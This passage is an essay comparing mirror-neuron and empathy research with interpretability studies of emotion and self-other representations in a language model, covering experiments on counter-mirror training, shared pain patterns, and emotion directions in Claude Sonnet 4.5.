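The brain must also keep track of who is acting. A cell that fires equally for one's own grasp and someone else's doesn't indicate whose grasp it is, so other activity has to identify the agent. Gallese and Goldman attribute this to vision, since the monkey can see the other's hand. Researchers later found cells that could identify the agent more directly. About 20% of the F5 neurons that respond to observed hand actions do not fire when the monkey performs an action in the dark. Similar cells, which respond selectively to information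 about others, exist in many other brain areas and in several species. They are often intermingled with mirror neurons and with cells that respond only to the animal's own actions.

### Mirroring as a learned association

Cook and colleagues think mirror neurons acquire their matching responses through a domain-general learning process, which links any two events that reliably go together. When a baby watches its own hand close, visual neurons respond to the sight at about the same time as motor neurons close the hand. When activity in one group regularly predicts activity in the other, the connection between them strengthens, until the sight alone makes the motor neurons fire. A dog learns that a bell means food by the same process. If mirror neurons had instead evolved to help animals understand one another, their matching responses would be some evidence that they do so.

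Babies have many chances to learn such links, because they spend much of their waking time looking at their own moving hands, and adults imitate them about once a minute in face-to-face play. The account also explains why some mirror neurons fire at the sound of crumpling plastic or the sight of pliers gripping food, which otherwise looks odd because the ancestors of monkeys never encountered either. Logically related cells would develop wherever one individual's action regularly precedes a different action by another, as when one lets go of an object and the other takes it.

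Learned links should also be reversible. Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Cecilia Heyes tested this in 2007. They delivered a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex while people watched a hand, and measured the twitch the pulse caused in the muscles of the index and little fingers. At first, the twitch in each finger's muscle was larger when people saw that same finger move. In what researchers call counter-mirror training, the participants then spent about 90 minutes moving their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards the pattern had reversed, and seeing an index finger move produced the larger twitch in the little finger.

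Hickok also concludes from this result that the participants' motor response no longer matched what they thought they were seeing, since they presumably did not start mistaking index fingers for little fingers. The experiment did not test their recognition, but the assumption is hard to doubt. Training can also attach these responses to things that have no goals. After about 50 minutes of opening and closing a hand in time with a robotic pincer, people involuntarily imitated the pincer as strongly as they did a human hand. *fMRI Evidence of ‘Mirror’ Responses to Geometric Shapes* reports the same kind of effect in brain activity, with shapes that neither look nor move like a body.

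There is some evidence that training leaves part of the response untouched. Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026), in *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, asked people to bend or straighten their fingers according to the colour of a cue, while a hand on the screen bent or straightened its own. People respond faster when the hand does the same as they do, and the difference in reaction time measures how strongly they tend to imitate. Forty participants then spent a session of 720 trials doing the opposite of what the hand did. Their tendency to imitate fell by between a third and a half when the cue came after the hand had moved, but it hardly changed when the two came together:

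| Delay between the hand's movement and the cue | Imitation effect before training | Imitation effect after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 23 ms | 21 ms |
| 100 ms | 47 ms | 31 ms |
| 200 ms | 47 ms | 23 ms |
| 300 ms | 39 ms | 21 ms |
| 400 ms | 34 ms | 17 ms |

Genovese and colleagues suggest that a fast, rigid route produces imitation, and that training adds a slower, more flexible one. But in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues (2014) had found that training changed the response to finger twitches as soon as it appeared, 200 ms after the movement began. The two experiments measure different things, and Genovese and colleagues accept that longer training might change the early effect too. One session is very little compared with a lifetime of watching one's own hands. Even if a rigid copying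 route exists, this would show only that people copy quickly, not that copying helps them understand.

Studies of infants provide some support for the view that mirror responses are learned. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* (2026), four-month-olds who played daily with a toy containing a mirror later showed a greater increase in sensorimotor activity when they saw other babies' faces than infants whose toy had no mirror. They did not become more likely to mimic the faces. However, Bonini and colleagues point to a genetic variant in monkeys that is associated with a lack of cells responding to others' actions in one frontal area, although the animals can still learn associations normally. This suggests that genes shape where such cells can develop, even if experience determines what they respond to.

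A learned match could still be useful. *Learning to understand others' actions* makes this point, and Cook and colleagues agree that knowing where the cells come from doesn't settle what they do. They mention an area of the visual cortex that is important for reading, though writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. But if ordinary association produces matching cells, as the learning account holds, the match alone doesn't show what the cells are for, and researchers need separate evidence that an animal uses them to understand anything.

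### Understanding actions that one cannot perform

Hickok objects that people recognise actions they cannot perform, such as barking and flying, and that someone who has never touched a saxophone can recognise saxophone playing. If understanding an action consisted in activating one's own motor representation of it, people should not understand such actions. In a 2004 brain-imaging study, people watched humans, monkeys and dogs biting food or communicating. Their mirror areas responded to biting by all three species, to a human talking and to a monkey lip-smacking, but not to a dog barking, although the viewers presumably knew what the dog was doing. Steinhorst and Funke add that rhesus monkeys, which do not throw, respond appropriately to someone who makes a throwing movement.

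Brain injuries can also affect performing and recognising actions separately. One study of 22 patients with damage to the left hemisphere found no correlation between how well they recognised actions and how well they used real objects (r = −0.13). One patient used every object correctly but recognised only 20% of the actions. Another study, of 37 patients, did find a correlation between using objects and recognising mimed actions (r = 0.58), but some patients could use objects without recognising the actions, and others the reverse. We would expect a correlation across patients if strokes often damage neighbouring areas together. The individual exceptions matter more, because they show that a person can lose the ability to perform actions and still recognise them.

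Rizzolatti and Corrado Sinigaglia replied in 2010 by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. They argue that someone who has never played the saxophone can label what a saxophonist is doing, but only motor experience provides a "real understanding", which they call understanding from the inside. Steinhorst and Funke object that this makes the theory impossible to refute. If understanding from the inside means the kind that comes with mirror activity, no experiment could find one without the other. They ask for a measure of understanding that is independent of mirror neuron activity.

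Hickok discusses a suggestion by Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza that motor knowledge enriches concepts that people can have without it. For example, a saxophonist might notice that an actor is holding the instrument wrongly, while other viewers see only someone playing a saxophone. If they are right, motor experience plays a limited part in understanding.

Experiments that disrupt the motor system are consistent with this view. Bonini and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the hand area of the premotor cortex made people less accurate at recognising mimed hand actions, and stimulation of the lip area did the same for mouth actions. Because the effect depended on which area was stimulated, a general disturbance of attention is an unlikely explanation. Motor areas therefore help people recognise actions, even though the patients show that people can often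 recognise actions they cannot perform.

### One movement, two intentions

*Conceptualizing and testing action understanding* (Thompson, Bird and Catmur, 2019) distinguishes several meanings of "understanding an action". An observer may identify the action from the body's position and movement, such as a grip between finger and thumb. The observer may also identify the action's immediate goal, such as picking up a cup, which different movements can achieve. Or the observer may identify the intention, the hidden mental state that motivates the action. Of these, only identifying the intention is clearly part of theory of mind.

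Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod used a thought experiment in 2005 to show that matching someone's movements is not enough to identify their intentions. Dr Jekyll, a surgeon, removes the appendix of an anaesthetised patient. Mr Hyde, a sadist, makes exactly the same movements with a scalpel on a victim who is awake. An observer who only matched the movements would be in the same motor state both times and could not tell that Jekyll wants to heal and Hyde wants to cause pain.

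In the same year, an experiment appeared to show that mirror areas do distinguish intentions. In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005) scanned 23 people while they watched a hand grasp a cup. In one scene the table was laid for tea, so the hand was probably picking up the cup to drink, and in another tea was over, so it was probably clearing up. Other clips showed the two tables without a hand, or the hand and cup without a table.

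One area of the right frontal cortex responded more to a grasp in a scene than to either the grasp or the scene alone. It also responded more when the scene suggested drinking than when it suggested cleaning (p < 0.003), even though both showed the same mixture of grips. Without a hand, the two scenes produced no reliable difference (p > 0.19). Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that the area codes why someone acts as well as what they do. They proposed that seeing a grasp in a familiar setting activates "logically related" cells for the movement that usually comes next, such as bringing the cup to the mouth.

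The experiment is good evidence that the setting affects activity in this area, but weaker evidence that the area works out intentions. All the participants recognised that the hand in the second scene was cleaning up, yet the area responded much less to that scene. Iacoboni and colleagues attribute the difference to people having more practice at drinking, which suggests the strength of the response depends on how familiar the movement is rather than on how well the observer understands it.

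Their explanation also leaves out how the observer gets from the table to the intention. A learned association could connect a finished meal with clearing up. Fogassi and colleagues had found cells in monkeys that responded differently to the same grasp depending on whether the experimenter was about to eat the food or put it in a container, but the container was visible only when the experimenter was about to place the food. Cook and colleagues compare this to a rat that hears the same tone in two boxes with different smells, and has learned to expect a shock in one and food in the other. The monkey may simply be using the container to predict the next movement, which would be behaviour-reading.

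Iacoboni and colleagues write that to ascribe an intention "is to infer a forthcoming new goal". Under this definition, predicting the next movement is enough. Drinking and clearing up require different next movements, but Jekyll and Hyde make the same movements from beginning to end. To tell them apart, an observer has to use other information, such as whether the patient is asleep, and connect it with what each man wants.

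### Whether the goal comes before the match

Gergely Csibra asks in *Mirror neurons and action observation* whether mirroring involves simulation at all. In 2007, he raised a difficulty about what mirror neurons are supposed to copy. If they faithfully reproduce the observed movement, they reveal little about its goal, since one movement can serve many goals. If they reproduce the goal instead, they are less like a mirror, and something must already have identified the goal.

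Csibra proposed that mirror activity results from understanding an action, which reverses the order in the matching argument. In his account, other parts of the brain first infer the actor's goal from the objects present, the obstacles and the direction of the movement. The motor system then computes how the observer would achieve that goal, which fills in details of the action and helps to predict the next movement.

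This easily explains the hidden grasp. The monkey knows an object is behind the screen and expects the hand to take it, so its motor system prepares the corresponding grasp even though it sees no grasp to copy. It also explains why many cells are only broadly congruent, since the observer may reach the same goal in a different way. Hickok suggests that the earlier step could happen in the superior temporal sulcus, a visual region that sends information to the parietal mirror area. Cells there distinguish many actions, including walking, reaching and tearing, and do not appear to fire when the monkey acts.

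More recent findings support part of this. Bonini and colleagues describe mirror activity that anticipates an action instead of following it, and signals that run from frontal areas back to parietal and visual ones when people watch a familiar sequence of actions in its natural order. But they also cite an experiment in which stimulating the inferior parietal lobule made people worse at judging an actor's intention from hand movements. If mirror areas only received conclusions from elsewhere, disrupting them should have had little effect on that judgement. Information probably travels both ways, and motor areas help when the way a hand moves gives a clue to what it will do next.

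### Why false beliefs need more than a match

In the Sally-Anne story, a child whose state matched Sally's would believe that the chocolate is in the basket, and so would give the wrong answer when asked where it really is. A child who used their own belief to predict Sally's behaviour would say that she will look in the box. To answer both questions correctly, the child has to keep two conflicting beliefs separate and know which one is Sally's.

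There is also no action to mirror when the experimenter asks the question, because Sally hasn't reached for anything yet. Her belief, unlike a grasp, isn't visible, so the observer has to infer it from her earlier absence from the room.

Alvin Goldman accepts that mirroring covers only a limited range of mental states. In his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, he treats it as a simple form of simulation and describes a more demanding form that relies on imagination. The observer feeds pretend beliefs and wants into their own decision-making, lets it run, and attributes the result to the other person instead of acting on it. For this to work, the observer must also hold back what they themselves know, which Goldman calls quarantine:

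| | The child decides for itself | The child simulates Sally |
|---|---|---|
| Belief fed in | the chocolate is in the box | the chocolate is in the basket (pretend) |
| Want fed in | to get the chocolate | to get the chocolate (pretend) |
| Process | the child's own decision-making | the child's own decision-making |
| Result | look in the box | look in the basket |
| Use of the result | the child acts on it | the child expects it of Sally |

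On this account, the child uses the same decision-making process for itself and for Sally, but with different beliefs as input. Evidence for this kind of simulation would be a single process that works on either person's beliefs. A single state active in both cases would not be enough, and in a false-belief story it might be a sign of failure.

Goldman's account predicts that if quarantine fails, the child's own knowledge enters the simulation and the child answers "box", as three-year-olds tend to do. This mistake alone does not favour simulation, because theory theorists can explain it by saying that young children don't yet know that beliefs can be false. Bloom and German would point to the other demands of the task.

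A more serious difficulty is explaining where the pretend belief comes from. Before the child can feed "the chocolate is in the basket" into its decision-making, it has to work out that Sally believes this. It might do so by a further simulation, imagining the scene from Sally's position, first in the room and then outside it. But it would still have to keep track of which events Sally saw so that it could leave out the rest. Simulation is a good explanation of how people get from a belief to a prediction, but a weaker one of how they arrive at the belief, which is the part a false-belief task is meant to test.

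### What defenders and critics now accept

Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) reports that mirror neurons have dropped out of scientific discussion since Hickok and Gallese debated them publicly in 2015. Research has continued, though, and has narrowed the disagreement.

Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed a decade of brain-imaging, patient and stimulation studies. They conclude that mirror areas contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as telling one grip from another, but not to inferring intentions. They found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements. Repeated attempts failed to find evidence for the proposal that faulty mirror neurons cause autism. Thompson and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that mirror neurons help to identify actions, but little that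 they help to identify goals or intentions.

The finding that stimulating the parietal lobe impaired judgements of intention conflicts with this less than it seems to. The participants judged intentions from hand movements, and people can reach differently for the same object depending on what they mean to do with it. An area that processes fine details of movement would help with such judgements without representing the intentions themselves, but it would not help in the scalpel case.

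Bonini and colleagues now see the main role of mirror areas as preparing a suitable response to another's action, much as the sight of a cup prepares the hand to grasp it. The response may or may not resemble the action. Hickok had raised a similar point as an objection, since a player who sees someone throw a ball needs to catch it, not throw. If the cells exist largely to prepare responses, matching the observed action is only one form their activity can take.

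Bonini and colleagues also put more weight on the neurons that respond selectively to others. Researchers have found that such cells encode, among other things, another individual's choices, rewards and beliefs. By the standard of the Sally-Anne story, these cells are better candidates for theory of mind than mirror neurons, because they could represent what Sally believes while other cells represent where the chocolate really is.

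## What brain studies of empathy mean by a shared representation

Neuroscientists have made an argument about feelings that resembles the one about mirror neurons and actions. Some brain regions are active both when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. Many researchers concluded that people understand another's pain through a "shared representation" of it. That phrase can mean at least three things:

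- Same place: one brain region is active in both cases.
- Same pattern: the activity takes the same form in both cases, so a classifier trained on one also works on the other.
- Same causal role: the brain relies on one process for both, so changing how it handles a person's own pain also changes how it handles someone else's.

The same brain region could be active when a person has a feeling and when they see someone else have it, but with quite different patterns of activity. The same pattern could also appear in both cases without affecting what the person feels or judges.

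### Same place

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). Sixteen couples took part, according to HealthDay. The woman lay in a brain scanner and her partner sat next to it. Electrodes on their right hands gave them painful or harmless shocks. Singer and colleagues compared the woman's brain activity when she received a painful shock and when a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one.

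The brainstem, the cerebellum, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. The anterior insula is the front of a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex is on the brain's inner surface. Activity in these two areas was stronger in women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires, so they matter most for the argument about empathy. Areas that register the physical sensation of pain, such as the somatosensory cortex, responded only to the woman's own shocks. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the unpleasantness of pain but not the sensation.

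In *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (2020), Fallon, Roberts and Stancak drew on 39 studies of empathy for observed pain, with 1,112 participants. They describe the anterior insula and the cingulate as the main focus of earlier research.

The overlap in location is therefore well established, but these regions respond to much more than pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, cite a survey of over 3,500 imaging studies in which both regions were among the most often active across all kinds of tasks. Parts of the cingulate that respond to pain are active even in people born unable to feel it. A woman who learns that her partner is about to get a shock may become alert or upset, and either reaction could activate these regions without any representation of pain.

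### Same pattern

Krishnan and colleagues looked for brain activity that tracks how much pain someone feels or sees. In one session, a device heated the forearm or foot of 28 volunteers to 46, 47 or 48°C. In another, the volunteers looked at pictures of injuries to other people's hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to themselves. They rated the pain after each trial.

Krishnan and colleagues used two whole-brain patterns. The pattern for felt pain came from earlier research, and they trained the pattern for seen pain on the new scans. Like a linear probe, each pattern turns a scan into a single score, using one weight for every voxel, the smallest cube of tissue the scanner measures. To test a pattern, they took a high-pain and a low-pain scan from the same person and checked whether the high-pain scan scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

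| Pattern | High or low felt pain | High or low seen pain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Trained on seen pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% was reliably different from chance. The weights of the two patterns were also almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). The pattern for seen pain relied on areas that people use when they think about others' thoughts, including the temporoparietal junction, on the side of the brain toward the back.

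Krishnan and colleagues then trained new patterns using only the parts of the insula and cingulate that were active in both sessions. No pattern trained on one kind of pain predicted the other with more than 54% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the whole-brain result, because these regions carried little information about how bad a seen injury was, so no pattern within them could predict it well, whatever the pattern was trained on. Even patterns trained on seen pain predicted it with only 71% accuracy in the insula, and their 57% accuracy in the cingulate was no better than chance.

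The two conditions also differed in more than whose pain it was. The volunteers felt painful heat on their skin but saw injuries in pictures, so some of the difference between the patterns may reflect the difference between touch and sight. They also imagined the injuries happening to themselves, so the "vicarious" pain was partly their own imagined pain.

Other studies have found a common pattern. In *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016) gave 19 women painful shocks and disgusting tastes of matched unpleasantness, and had them watch another person receive the same. They trained a classifier to tell from a woman's brain activity whether a shock she received was painful or harmless, then tested it on shocks to the other person. It did better than chance using activity in the left anterior insula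 and in the cingulate. It also generalized from a woman's own pain to the other person's disgust, so the common pattern is not specific to pain. The pattern may reflect unpleasantness, or how much an event stands out.

The effects were small. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured accuracy by d′, which is 0 at chance, and several of the key values were between 0.2 and 0.3. A classifier with a d′ of 0.3 and no bias towards either answer is right about 56% of the time. In the right anterior insula, separate classifiers could detect a woman's own pain and the other person's pain, but a classifier trained on one kind of pain did not reliably detect the other.

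A much larger study found a common pattern that does seem fairly specific to pain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, scanned 238 people while they looked at injured limbs, faces in pain and harmless versions of both. A pattern trained on these scans distinguished painful from harmless pictures with 91% accuracy. In a separate group of 33 people who received heat, it distinguished high from low felt pain with 94% accuracy. It distinguished upsetting pictures without pain from neutral ones with 59% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. That figure would have been higher if the pattern reflected a general response to unpleasant things, although the upsetting pictures were more varied, which may have made them harder to classify.

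These results conflict with those of Krishnan and colleagues less than they seem to. The two patterns for seen pain were almost unrelated (r = 0.04). One tracked how painful an injury seemed, while the other separated painful pictures from harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the instructions mattered, since their participants only had to watch, and that a larger sample produces patterns that carry over better to felt pain.

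A more general reason to count the positive result more heavily is that training a classifier produces only one set of weights that works, and many others might work nearly as well. If that set fails to carry over from seen to felt pain, another might still succeed. Krishnan and colleagues accept that their method was not designed to find whatever the two have in common. Their experiment shows that some brain activity tracks felt pain but not seen pain, and that other activity tracks seen pain but not felt pain. It does not exclude a common pattern alongside these, and Zhou and colleagues appear to have found one.

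### Same causal role

A common pattern may still play no part in empathy. To test this, researchers have to change how people process their own pain and see whether their response to someone else's pain changes too. Steering a language model follows the same reasoning, though the tools for people are much cruder.

In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) had a doctor give participants a fake painkiller and describe it as expensive and highly effective. The experimenters then secretly weakened a few shocks to convince participants that it worked. Participants next received shocks themselves and watched someone else, who they knew had taken no medicine, apparently receive them. The 49 people in the placebo group rated both their own pain and the other person's pain lower than 53 controls did, and found the other person's pain less unpleasant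 to watch. Activity in the insula and cingulate was lower in both situations, by a similar amount.

In a second experiment, 50 people took the fake painkiller, and half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. Placebos relieve pain partly by releasing these opioids. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect on people's own pain and on their ratings of the other person's pain.

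This is better evidence of a common process than overlapping activity is, because the experimenters caused the change. But the placebo could have affected empathy even if the brain processes the two kinds of pain separately, because people whose own shocks feel mild may conclude that the other person's are mild too. They would be using their own pain as evidence about the other person's, much as an ape can use its experience with a barrier to infer what someone else sees through it. The naltrexone result fits this explanation equally well, since the drug made people's own shocks hurt more again. Rütgen and colleagues acknowledge that the drug's effect on empathy may have been indirect. They also removed ten people from the placebo group in the first experiment because the pill had not worked on them, so the two groups were no longer strictly random.

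In a later experiment from the same laboratory in Vienna, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove the influence of expectations. For *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, they gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's signal. The researchers expected naltrexone to make the shocks hurt more, but people rated their own pain lower after taking it. The table gives the changes in ratings from all three experiments in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where negative values mean lower ratings.

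| Rating | Placebo, compared with controls | Naltrexone added to the placebo | Naltrexone without a painkiller story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −0.79 | +0.62 | −0.43 |
| The other person's pain | −0.52 | +0.70 | −0.21 |
| Unpleasantness of watching | −0.44 | +0.63 | −0.36 |

In the 2026 experiment, the fall in ratings of the other person's pain was not statistically reliable. This rating matters most for theory of mind because it is the only one in which participants attribute a state to someone else, whereas the unpleasantness they rate is their own feeling. The evidence that naltrexone affected the two pain ratings differently is weak (p = 0.077), so the drug may have had an effect on judgements of the other person that was too small to detect with 35 people. A technical fault also left Braunstein and colleagues without usable brain scans.

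Studies have not always reproduced the placebo effect on empathy either. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 people on a placebo with 45 controls. The placebo group put less effort into sparing someone else pain but, unlike in earlier studies, the groups did not differ in empathy. Braunstein and colleagues note that other laboratories have not yet replicated the placebo studies, although another group found similar effects with paracetamol. There is moderate evidence that people's own pain affects how they feel about another person's pain, and less evidence that it affects how much pain they think that person is in.

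### Whose pain it is

The brain has to keep track of who is in pain, just as it has to keep track of who is acting. If seeing someone else in pain put the brain in exactly the same state as being in pain, a person who saw a friend touch a hot stove would pull back their own hand and check it for a burn.

As a simplified example, suppose the brain represents pain with two numbers. The first tracks pain and the second tracks whose it is, with positive values for oneself and negative values for another person. One's own pain might be (2, 1) and a friend's (2, −1). A classifier that reads only the first number gets 2 both times and finds a common pattern for pain, while one that reads only the second gets 1 and −1 and can tell the two people apart. The cosine similarity of the two states is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Researchers could report a shared representation or separate ones, depending on which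 number their classifier used.

This kind of marker is not enough when two people have different feelings at once. Suppose Anna is in pain and Ben is relieved. If a brain added together its activity for pain, relief, Anna and Ben, the total would be the same as if Ben were in pain and Anna relieved. The brain therefore has to link each feeling to the person who has it, for instance by using separate groups of cells for each person.

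Brain activity does carry information about whether people are thinking about themselves or someone else. Açıl, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing*, trained whole-brain patterns on scans of 21 adults. The adults judged how well adjectives described their own personality, judged how well they described another person, or counted the adjectives' syllables. Açıl and colleagues then tested the patterns on 211 people from seven other samples, again by comparing pairs of scans:

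| What the pattern had to detect | Accuracy in new samples |
|---|---|
| Thinking about either person, as opposed to the control task | 98% |
| Thinking about oneself | 82% |
| Thinking about the other person | 77% |
| Thinking about oneself as opposed to the other person | 78% |

Thinking about oneself and thinking about someone else therefore have much in common, but a classifier can usually tell them apart. Its accuracy rose to 90% when it was trained on data from several laboratories. Activity in some individual regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, was enough to distinguish the two. The patterns were less clear-cut in a different task, in which people learned how likeable strangers found them or their romantic partner. The pattern for oneself responded most to feedback about oneself, but also somewhat to feedback about the partner. The pattern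 for others did not distinguish any of the conditions.

These experiments concern personality, so they do not show how the brain marks whose pain it is. People also know far more about themselves than about the person they judged in the training task, whom they had met in an earlier experiment, and the classifier may partly detect this difference in knowledge. Still, the separation varies as one might expect of a self-other marker. It was weaker in 40 people with schizophrenia, which often involves an altered sense of self, than in 48 healthy adults, and stronger in older adolescents than in younger ones.

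Rütgen and colleagues argue that when people use their own feelings to understand others, they can fail to distinguish those feelings from the other person's. Their placebo experiment may be an example. Participants knew that the other person had taken no painkiller, so their own relief was no reason to think the shocks hurt that person less. Their lower ratings of the other person's pain are evidence that people draw on their own pain when they judge someone else's, though in this case doing so misled them.

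## Features that language models share between self and others

In an experiment on empathy, it is easy to tell self from other: either the woman in the scanner gets the shock or her partner does. A language model has no nerves that would mark some states as its own. When researchers report that a model shares features between self and others, "self" can mean at least three things:

- The reader: the model as it processes a whole story, with every fact available to it. In the Sally-Anne story, the reader has the information that the chocolate is in the box, and Sally is the other.
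- The present speaker: whoever's words the model is processing or producing at the moment. In a chat, this alternates between the user and the Assistant, the character whose replies the model writes.
- The model itself: the system a user has in mind when asking a chatbot whether it is conscious.

Studies that probe for beliefs usually compare a story character, such as Sally, with the reader. Studies of emotion in conversations compare one speaker with another. Neither comparison includes the model itself. This is easy to miss because the Assistant is both the current speaker during its own turns and the character people address when they ask the model about itself. A direction that tracks the Assistant's fear during those turns might track the fear of whoever is speaking.

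### Emotion directions in Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "smug" and "serene". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the layers and averaged it over each story from the fiftieth token on. The direction for an emotion e is then

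v_e = (mean activation over stories about e) − (mean activation over all the emotions)

They also removed the components that varied most in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

These directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel really great, have just taken Tylenol and would like help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" direction became more active in later layers.

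The user in the example is cheerful, yet the "terrified" direction became more active during the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the danger of the situation, not the speaker's feelings. They describe the directions as tracking whichever emotion is most relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. This is often the speaker's emotion, but a "terrified" direction that attributed fear to speakers would have to stay inactive when a speaker is happily unaware of danger.

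### The present speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model represents the Assistant's emotions differently from other people's. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. Without this randomization, a probe for the user's sadness could succeed by detecting the Assistant's sympathy, because a sad user normally gets a sympathetic reply.

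They then computed four directions for each emotion, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from:

| | During the human's turns | During the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| The Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two "present speaker" directions were very similar. For example, the direction for the human's fear while the human talks was close to the one for the Assistant's fear while the Assistant talks. The two "other speaker" directions were also very similar, but the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal.

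Neither set is specific to the Human or the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern when they renamed the two speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when the dialogue was part of a story the Assistant was telling. The directions from the original third-person stories were closer to the present-speaker set, so the model seems to represent the feelings of a story's main character much as it represents those of someone speaking.

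The model uses the same direction for the speaker's fear whether the Assistant or the user is speaking, but it uses a different direction for the current listener's fear. Whether it "shares" emotion features between self and other therefore depends on whether the comparison is between the Assistant and the user or between the speaker and the listener.

The closest parallel to a mirror neuron would be a direction that responds equally to the speaker's fear and the listener's, but Sofroniew and colleagues found almost no overlap between how the model represents the two. The overlap they did find is between the user and the Assistant when each is the one speaking. While the user is talking, the model predicts the user's next words with the same machinery it later uses for the Assistant's. This is more like a novelist writing both parts of a conversation than a monkey watching an experimenter,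 as in the mirror neuron studies.

The other-speaker directions should also be interpreted carefully, because Sofroniew and colleagues think they partly represent how the present speaker is likely to react. If a user is furious, the direction for the user's anger during the Assistant's reply may also represent some of the Assistant's caution. Choosing the characters' emotions at random does not fully solve this, because even a cheerful character may answer an angry one cautiously. A probe could therefore identify the other person's anger correctly by detecting this reaction, even if the model had no separate representation of that anger.

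### Different directions with the same arrangement

The two sets of emotion vectors point in different directions, but the emotions are arranged similarly within each set. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of the 171 emotions within each set and found that the two tables closely matched. For example, if fear is close to nervousness and far from happiness in one set, it is in the other too.

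A small example with four numbers shows how this is possible:

| Emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Nervous | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Happy | (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.8, 0.6) |

Every direction has length 1, so the cosine of two directions is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Within the present-speaker set, afraid and nervous have a cosine of 0.8, afraid and happy −0.8, and nervous and happy −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28. The three cosines within the other-speaker set are the same. But any present-speaker direction has a cosine of 0 with any other-speaker direction, because one is nonzero only in the first two numbers and the other only in the last two.

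Having a separate set of directions for each role lets a model represent two people's feelings at once. The total is (1, 0, −0.8, 0.6) if the speaker is afraid and the listener happy, and (−0.8, 0.6, 1, 0) if the speaker is happy and the listener afraid. This avoids the problem in the earlier example of Anna's pain and Ben's relief, where adding everything together made it impossible to tell who felt what.

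The matching geometry shows that the model's representations of the speaker's emotions and of other people's cover the same range, as any two good records of human feeling would. It doesn't show that the model understands other people's feelings through its representation of the speaker's. A model could in principle convert between the two sets, since swapping the first two numbers with the last two in the example turns one into the other, but they could match even if it never did this. English and French maps of the same city agree on which streets are close together, even if nobody made one from the other. Sofroniew and colleagues would expect a similar arrangement of emotions even from a simple program that turns the emotion words into vectors.

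### Remembering who feels what

Two sets of directions are not enough for a story with five characters. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. One text might describe a nervous woman and her calm friend, then refer back to the friend as "her".

When one of the two people was mentioned again, the direction for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and became stronger in the later ones, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to use its attention heads to retrieve the mentioned person's emotion from the earlier text.

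Theory of mind requires matching feelings to the right people, and the model does so here. But the texts stated each person's emotion outright, so the model didn't have to infer it. The model may store the fact that the friend is calm in the same way it stores the fact that her coat is green.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction in the model that would track a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion didn't matter to the current words. Similarly, a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Such a direction for the Assistant would be a better candidate for a state of the model itself than a direction that follows the text.

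Researchers generated dialogues in which an introduction described a character's emotional state. The character then showed the emotion, hid it, talked about something neutral, wrote a story or discussed other people. A classifier trained on all five kinds of dialogue chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues it had not seen, it was right 71% of the time when the character showed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it and 39% when the topic was neutral.

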